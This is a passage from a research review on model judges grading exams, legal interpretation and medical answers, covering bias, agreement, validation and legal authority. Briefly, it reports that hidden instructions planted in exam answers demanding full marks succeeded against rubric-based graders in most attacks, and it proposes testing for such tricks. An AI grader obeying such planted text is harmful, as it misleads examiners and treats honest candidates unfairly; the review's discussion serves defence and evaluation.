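A more capable model would not necessarily side with A more often. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was a machine. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, yet as judges they gave the contested answers similar averages of 6.0 and 6.5.

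### Is siding with the majority a fault?

When a judge must give a single mark, the majority reading is a reasonable default. A randomly assigned examiner would most likely use that reading, and a judge that always applies it treats all candidates alike. Applying A's reading to every third script would reproduce the examiners' disagreement, but it would be less fair. B's view also deserves extra weight because B wrote the model answer and presumably knew what the question was meant to test.

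The default helped the candidates here, but it is riskier when the majority is stricter, because it could fail an answer that the minority accepts for good reasons. An examiner needs to know that qualified colleagues disagree about a question, whether or not it has one right answer in theory. The leading models' printed explanations usually mention the missing section, but none mentions that the regulation does not specify how much weight that section carries.

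Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people normally settle the matter. People and institutions do this too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences with models: many people consult the same few models, users tend to treat the reply as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or appeal procedure.

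Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main legal example is *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that such an installation can be considered part of landscaping, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that "landscaping" can mean improving the look of land, maintaining plants or altering the environment more generally. A judge would normally compare these meanings and give public reasons for choosing one, which other lawyers could criticise or appeal against.

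The best reply is that a court has to decide whether the insurer pays, and that a word's ordinary meaning is by definition the one most readers would give it. If so, the court needs the majority reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that supporters of the method expect models to find this reading more accurately than judges who rely on dictionaries or intuition. Supporters also expect the method to be cheap and to leave judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful.

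This reply justifies choosing a reading, but it doesn't show that a model's answer is a good measure of majority usage. An answer that reverses when the prompt changes is poor evidence of what most readers think. A survey would show whether readers split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45, which a plain "yes" does not. The reply is weaker still for exams and religious rulings, where the question is often whether an answer is defensible, which it can be even if most experts would not give it.

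Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that agreement between models can make the problem worse by creating a false impression that only one reading exists. In the Thai study, for example, someone who saw only the three leading models' alpha of .68 on the disputed question would not suspect that the examiners were divided.

One method they describe is to run a model several times with differently worded versions of the same policy and send a case to people if the verdict changes. This should catch some borderline cases but could miss the Thai ones. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical marks when it repeated its grading (alpha = .998), and rewording a regulation may not reveal a reading that the model has overlooked.

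### Taking sides in answers and in verdicts

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned when judging everyday moral dilemmas, compared with 35.2% for people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models can seem to agree with people on clear cases of who should receive a kidney but differ sharply on contested ones. A judge with such a narrow range of values might undervalue an ethics essay based on other values. However, both studies examined how models answer, not how they grade, and a model may grade by values that it would not use in its own answers.

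*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compares how models answer disputed questions with how they judge responses to them. One question was whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Five models, all now old, first answered the questions and could say that the matter was debatable. They then judged pairs of short responses, one defending each side, and could declare a tie. The models were fairly neutral when answering but took sides much more often when judging. A model that answers even-handedly may therefore still favor one side when it grades.

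When the models graded each response separately, the results were less consistent. The models were less neutral on controversial questions and matters of taste, but results for moral dilemmas and cultural norms varied between models.

A judge may also prefer a response without agreeing with it. The prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth as criteria, so a judge may have chosen the better-argued response. Another copy of the model checked that each response defended its side, but this does not show that the two were equally good. The experiment shows that judges often choose a winner on questions without a consensus, but it only suggests that their own opinions determine which side wins.

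Most evidence on political leanings comes from judges that classify answers by political position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different leanings: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. They agreed closely, with kappas of .84 to .91. On a scale where positive scores are left-wing, they gave a left-wing test answer an average of 50, a right-wing one −62 and a balanced one 16. The 16 may reflect a bias the judges share, or the balanced answer may have leaned slightly left, and one answer is not enough to tell which.

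Judges can agree much less on particular topics than they do overall. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges' scores for political stance had a correlation of .92 overall but .40 on gun control. Three judges in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) agreed least about answers on Russia and Ukraine, with alphas of .60 and .72 for two kinds of prompt, compared with .91 and .82 overall. An overall figure could therefore hide a judge's unreliability on the most divisive topics.

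*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a judge's leanings change its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts and scored them for bias towards one country. Hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on its scores, which is evidence against a strong national bias in this judge. But Claude was looking for inconsistencies between two answers, and a preference might matter more when a judge has to decide which side's argument is stronger.

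### Disagreement about cultural sensitivity

The Thai models mostly agreed with each other, but judges can disagree when a criterion is vague. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's replies in six languages. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it took account of cultural cues in the request.

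When judging replies to requests involving violence and other obvious harm, the judges gave the same verdict on cultural sensitivity only 54% to 61% of the time. Their agreement as measured by alpha was between −.04 and .03, depending on the language. Their alpha was around .9 on whether the reply had refused the request.

The alphas for cultural sensitivity ranged from .10 to .25 on replies to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. The judges agreed at least 85% of the time, so the alphas may be low partly because most verdicts went the same way, as in the human rights cases described earlier.

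The criterion seems to be part of the problem. The researchers read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it sometimes checked whether a reply contained cultural references and sometimes whether it avoided stereotypes. A reply could easily pass one test and fail the other. The study had no human grades, so it doesn't show whether people would have agreed more closely, or whether any of the judges favoured a particular culture.

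The contrast with the Thai exam may be due to the materials the judges were given. The Thai judges had a model answer and a detailed marking scale, while the judges of cultural sensitivity had no reference. When the researchers removed the Thai judges' model answer, their alpha fell from .77 to .47.

### Grading from within a named school

If a rule allows several readings, evaluators can tell the judge which one to use. For example, a ban on causing harm might cover only physical injury if read narrowly, but might also include distress or damage to someone's reputation if read broadly. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested such instructions with two approaches from American law. Textualists follow a rule's wording closely, while purposivists give more weight to its purpose.

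Five open models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from those that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Without instructions on how to read the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the cases for 20 of the rules. The models also judged replies under instructions to read the rules narrowly or broadly. Where these instructions produced opposite verdicts, all five models' verdicts without instructions matched the broad reading more often than the narrow one, although the pattern varied by rule.

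This preference may be related to the Thai result, since B and C gave credit for the substance of the good-faith argument while A required the missing section. The link is speculative, because the two studies used different models and very different tasks.

On the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues also tried ten more specific principles of legal interpretation. Giving all the models the same principle usually made them agree more, by an amount that varied by rule. Agreement on a rule requiring a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" improved with only a few of the principles.

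Greater agreement does not show that the models applied a school correctly. Telling them to read a rule very broadly could produce agreement just by making almost every reply comply, and no lawyers checked whether a textualist or purposivist would accept the verdicts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object that disagreement over what benefits humanity reflects reasonable moral differences, so making the models agree hides a choice that people should make openly. That objection is weaker when an institution has already chosen its school, as a Hanafi seminary has.

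Instructions can also change a model's verdicts by giving it a political outlook. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing conservative jurors judged cases more severely than models playing liberal ones, but they may have been acting out a stereotype of conservatives. A model told to grade as a Catholic or a Shafi'i scholar could also act out a stereotype, so scholars from that tradition would need to check its verdicts.

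The Thai data are public and would allow a more direct test. Researchers could state in the prompt that an answer without the decisive statute has unusable reasoning, then check whether the models' marks fall to A's level for the former directors' order but stay high for the new directors' order. If so, an exam board could correct the models' default with a single instruction. GPT-5 followed swapped references, which gives some reason to expect this of recent models, although accepting a different fact may be easier than applying a stricter standard of reasoning.

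## For which uses is there enough evidence to rely on a model judge?

The evidence is enough to rely on a model judge for ranking AI systems if experts in the field have checked the judge. It also supports using one to give feedback on practice work, mainly because a bad comment does limited harm there. Using one as a second reader of exams is promising but barely tested. No study supports letting a model judge grade for credit on its own or decide a real person's case.

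### What an error costs

When a judge ranks AI systems, one wrong verdict among many matters little. To be relied on for this, the judge should rank systems much as experts do on the same kind of answers, without favouring its own model family. Several legal benchmarks have compared their judge's ranking with one by experts, but theology has no comparable test. Nagl considers the best-supported design for comparing models to be a judge that uses an expert rubric and has been validated against lawyers.

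Small differences in a ranking are still unreliable. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used two judges to compare 11 models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Both judges ranked GPT-5.2 first, and their rankings correlated at .79, but only two models appeared in both top threes.

A ranking also measures only what the rubric rewards. Each of these cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 cases, other physicians found that the answers met 34% of the criteria on average. A judge that was stricter than physicians found that the 11 models met 40% to 52%. This does not prove that the models give better medical advice, because some criteria reward general warnings and disclaimers, which physicians may leave out of a short answer. The models met 60% of these general criteria but 39% of those specific to the case.

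A wrong comment on a practice exam can mislead a student, but the student can still ask a teacher before the real exam. The best evidence for this use would be a trial showing that students who received a model's feedback later did better than students who received none. Nagl cites a 2017 study in which individual feedback improved law students' grades, but nobody has tested whether a model's feedback does the same in law. German law students tended to prefer a tutor's feedback to a model's. Lenient marking is a particular danger because it may convince a failing student that they are ready. A law school could reduce this risk by giving students the model's comments without a grade.

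A model used as a second reader grades each script separately and alerts the examiner when the two grades are far apart. If the model is wrong, the examiner usually loses only some time, but might change a correct grade. In Cope and colleagues' study of American law exams, a review of the largest discrepancies found mistakes by both the professor and the model. A law school would also need to know whether the alerts improve examiners' decisions. To test this, it could have examiners reconsider a mixture of flagged and unflagged scripts, then ask a new panel that doesn't know which scripts were flagged whether the changes were improvements.

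When an exam counts for credit, a wrong grade can keep a candidate out of a profession. To grade alone, a model judge would have to pass and fail the right candidates on new exams at least as reliably as a second examiner, and treat unusual but defensible answers fairly. Nagl found no study showing that a model can do this. Candidates also have a reason to cheat, for example by hiding a demand for full marks in an answer. In a 2026 study that Nagl cites, hidden instructions like this succeeded against rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average.

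Deciding a real person's case is harder than grading an exam, because the exam supplies the facts. A court has to decide which witness to believe, and a physician may need to examine the patient. Evidence that a model can be relied on to decide such cases would have to come from following real ones for long enough to reveal any harm, and none of the studies described above provides it. The model judge at the Mayo Clinic came closest, but it checked an assistant's answers to patients and did not choose anyone's treatment.

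### Testing a judge in its own field

If a law faculty wants a model judge to mark its contract exams, at least three examiners should first grade the same scripts without seeing each other's grades or the judge's, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. The faculty can then compare the judge with each examiner, for example with the alternative annotator test. It should use different exams for adjusting the prompt and for the final test, because holding back a few scripts from the same exam would not show how the judge handles new questions.

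The faculty should report agreement for each criterion and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Suppose the examiners fail 20 of 100 scripts and the judge differs from them on ten, so agreement is 90%. The judge could have passed half of the failing scripts (ten of 20) or failed one in eight of the good ones (ten of 80).

Because the test has only 20 failing scripts, a judge that correctly fails all of them could still have a true error rate of up to about 14% on such scripts (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

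A candidate's grade should not depend on which run of the judge produced it, so the faculty needs to have the judge grade some scripts several times. Nagl suggests also varying the judge and the rubric version, then comparing how much each changes the grades with the real differences between scripts. These checks test only whether the grades are stable, so they can't show that the grades are correct.

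Test answers with known outcomes can reveal faults that don't show up with ordinary scripts. An empty answer, an off-topic answer and one that only copies the facts should score close to zero, and the reference solution should score high. The faculty can then change one thing at a time in a real script. Adding padding, hidden instructions or invented cases should not raise the grade, while removing the decisive reason should lower it. A defensible alternative, such as the student's argument about the faulty drill, should keep its credit.

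The faculty should repeat these tests whenever the model changes. Nagl cites *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of more than 100,000 essay gradings by models, as evidence that model updates can shift a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. On the German 18-point scale, a proportional shift would be 2.4 points, enough to fail many candidates who would have passed. Such shifts matter less for rankings. After adjusting for severity, the audit found no more ranking reversals than chance could explain.

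### Seven safeguards for exam grading

Nagl combines checks of this kind into seven safeguards for a judge that grades law exams with a rubric. Each safeguard has some support from law or other fields, but the combination is new and not yet proven.

| Safeguard | How it works | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific rubric | The examiner writes or approves criteria that credit arguments and allow other defensible solutions | Whether judges treat alternative solutions and follow-on errors fairly |
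| Quoted evidence | The judge quotes the passage that earns each point, and a program checks that the passage exists | Whether the passage really meets the criterion |
| Test answers | The judge grades answers with known outcomes before it grades real ones | Whether it resists tricks that nobody has tried yet |
| Repeated runs | The examiners measure how much grades vary between runs, judges and rubrics | Whether standards stay equal across scripts and versions |
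| Calibration | The examiners compare the judge with independent human grades | Whether the agreement carries over to new exams and models |
| Escalation | The judge refers difficult scripts to the examiner, who makes every final decision | Whether examiners correct a wrong grade that the judge proposes with confidence |
| Records and data protection | The system logs versions, quotations and human changes, and protects candidates' data | How much human review the law requires |

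The quotation check is useful but limited. In the watch example, a student might write that "a window display is an offer" only to reject this view in the next sentence, so the quotation would be genuine but misleading. When an argument is missing, there is nothing to quote. Nagl therefore treats a failed check as a fault in the system, which should lead to another run or to human review but never to a deduction.

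Escalation to a human examiner can't depend only on the judge's confidence, because confident mistakes are the most dangerous. Nagl would also refer scripts near the pass mark, contradictory answers and solutions that the rubric did not foresee. This can leave a lot of grading to people. In one calculus exam Nagl cites, about 70% of the items had to be referred for the results to match human accuracy. Under German law, the examiner has to read every script anyway, so a judge may make grading more consistent but will save less time than one might hope.

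It is also unclear how well examiners resist a bad suggestion. An examiner who sees a proposed grade of 12 before reading a script that deserves 7 may settle on 10. Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view first.

### Training a judge on physicians' decisions

An institution can also train a judge on its experts' past decisions. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on about 52,000 verdicts by physicians on yes-or-no criteria. They then compared three judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 further verdicts about answers from 11 models whose answers were not in the training data. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

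| Judge | First physician group | Second physician group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | .779 | .738 | .759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | .782 | .771 | .777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | .844 | .808 | .826 |

The trained judge matched the physicians clearly better than GPT-5.1 did, although GPT-5.1 is a much more capable general model from 2025. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3-8B better shows the effect of the training itself, an improvement of about .05.

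The trained judge was tested on new answers, but the cases and physicians were probably the same as in training. Each physician group graded 23 models on the same 250 cases, which matches the 12 models used for training plus the 11 used for testing. The judge may have learned how often each criterion is met, or how these physicians interpret it. It might do worse on new cases or at another hospital.

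General models may still be suitable judges despite this result. The untrained Qwen3-8B is one, and it matched the physicians about as well as the two groups of physicians matched each other (.772 on average). GPT-5.1 agreed with them only slightly less. It was too strict, marking 37% of criteria as met when the physicians marked 51% and 54%. It was prompted to be strict, so different instructions might have narrowed the gap.

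The study suggests that a general model's default standard can differ from a field's own, and that greater ability does not remove the difference. A model can learn the field's standard from expert decisions, but few traditions have tens of thousands of them. Elmahjub and colleagues' test of Islamic law had 140 expert-graded answers. In most fields, users will have to adjust the prompt instead and check the results on a small sample.

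The physicians' agreement with each other also varied, from .71 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to .84 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Some disagreements were about whether sensible general advice met a specific criterion, such as stating when to seek emergency care.

### Accepting a set of grades

Most validation studies ask each expert for one verdict, even if the expert would accept two. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that experts may then give different verdicts even when they agree on which ones are reasonable.

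Suppose ten examiners assess a borderline script. Three would accept only a pass, one would accept only a fail, and six would accept either. If they have to choose, the six may all fail the candidate out of caution. The majority verdict is then a fail, by seven to three, and a judge that returns "pass" counts as wrong, even though nine examiners would have accepted a pass and only seven a fail. Asking the examiners for every verdict they consider reasonable would reveal this.

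The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with raters who had to pick one verdict performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using all the verdicts raters considered reasonable, though the typical difference may be smaller. The experiment in the earlier version concerned toxic online comments, so the effect on exam grades could be larger or smaller.

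When examiners give a range of acceptable grades, a wide range such as 4 to 12 points makes almost every judge look good. A faculty should therefore ask examiners to justify the highest and lowest grades they would accept, and should report how wide the ranges are.

### Screening judges before experts grade anything

Expert grades are expensive, so it makes sense to eliminate poor judges before collecting them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes doing this in stages. Evaluators decide what to measure, check the scores for obvious faults, compare cheap local judges with leading commercial ones, and check whether judges favor models from their own family. They then test whether their conclusions depend on the choice of judge, and only after that do they ask experts to grade answers.

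The trial used 400 responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven qualities, two of the three local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. That standard was undemanding, since the commercial judges' correlation with each other was .34 on safety and at most .58 on any quality. The screening dropped the third local judge, which gave nearly constant scores on some qualities. It also revealed that some responses broke off before the end.

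One of the commercial judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged invented content in 39 responses where no other judge did. It may have raised false alarms or caught errors that the others missed. Only a dental hygiene expert could settle this, and none had graded the responses. Screening judges by their similarity to other judges could therefore eliminate the only one that is right. Such screening can save experts' time, but it isn't enough to justify relying on a judge.

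### Who has the authority to judge?

Even a model judge that passed every test of accuracy might have no authority to decide, because an examiner's authority comes from an appointment and a set of rules.

Nagl explains that in German exams that control entry to a profession, the examiner must personally read and evaluate each script. If a candidate raises a well-founded objection, the same examiner must personally reconsider the grade. A model's grade can therefore only be a suggestion, however accurate it is. Nagl argues that the exam regulations should also provide for any use of a model that influences the assessment.

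EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and laws that allow it with safeguards. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A model's grade may therefore still count as a fully automated decision if an examiner simply signs it off. It is still unsettled how thorough the examiner's review has to be.

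The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so they are regulated but not banned. Providers must test these systems for accuracy and resistance to manipulation. Universities that use them must keep logs, tell candidates about their use and appoint competent people to oversee them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt. The high-risk class also includes systems that help courts interpret and apply the law.

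In Islam, an opinion on a question of religious law (a fatwa) traditionally has to come from a mufti, a scholar with the necessary learning and character. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions, which sets standards for Islamic finance, requires a bank to have a board of at least three scholars, whose rulings bind the bank. A model could check a draft ruling against a legal manual for these scholars, but they would still have to adopt it. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that invented rulings can distort religious practice and undermine scholars' authority.

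### Should high agreement settle the matter?

The case for relying on a model judge because it agrees with human graders is strongest where human grading is inconsistent. In Hufeld's experiment, some exam scripts would have passed with one grader and failed with another. If a model agreed with a panel of examiners more closely than a single examiner did, using it would make grades depend less on luck and reach candidates sooner. Requiring a human grader would then protect the examiner's role but leave candidates worse off.

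Agreement is an average, so it is weak evidence about the grade on any one script, but this is equally true of human examiners. It is harder to replace the responsibility that a human examiner takes. When a candidate challenges a grade, the examiner has to consider the objection and answer for the result. A model can generate another explanation, but nobody can hold it responsible for the grade.

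People in authority can also change a tradition, as when a court overturns a precedent or a jurist gives a new ruling because circumstances have changed. A model judge that did the same would count as wrong in any test that measures agreement with existing verdicts. Replacing the experts entirely would also create a practical problem, because each new model must be compared with fresh expert grades, and experts have to stay in practice to provide them.

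High agreement is therefore a good reason to reconsider the rules about who may judge, but it does not give a model authority under the existing rules. A new rule might let a model's grade stand unless the candidate asks for a human one. Keeping a human examiner protects candidates only if the examiner actually reviews the model's grade. An exam board could test this in a trial by planting a few wrong grades among the model's proposals and counting how many the examiners correct.
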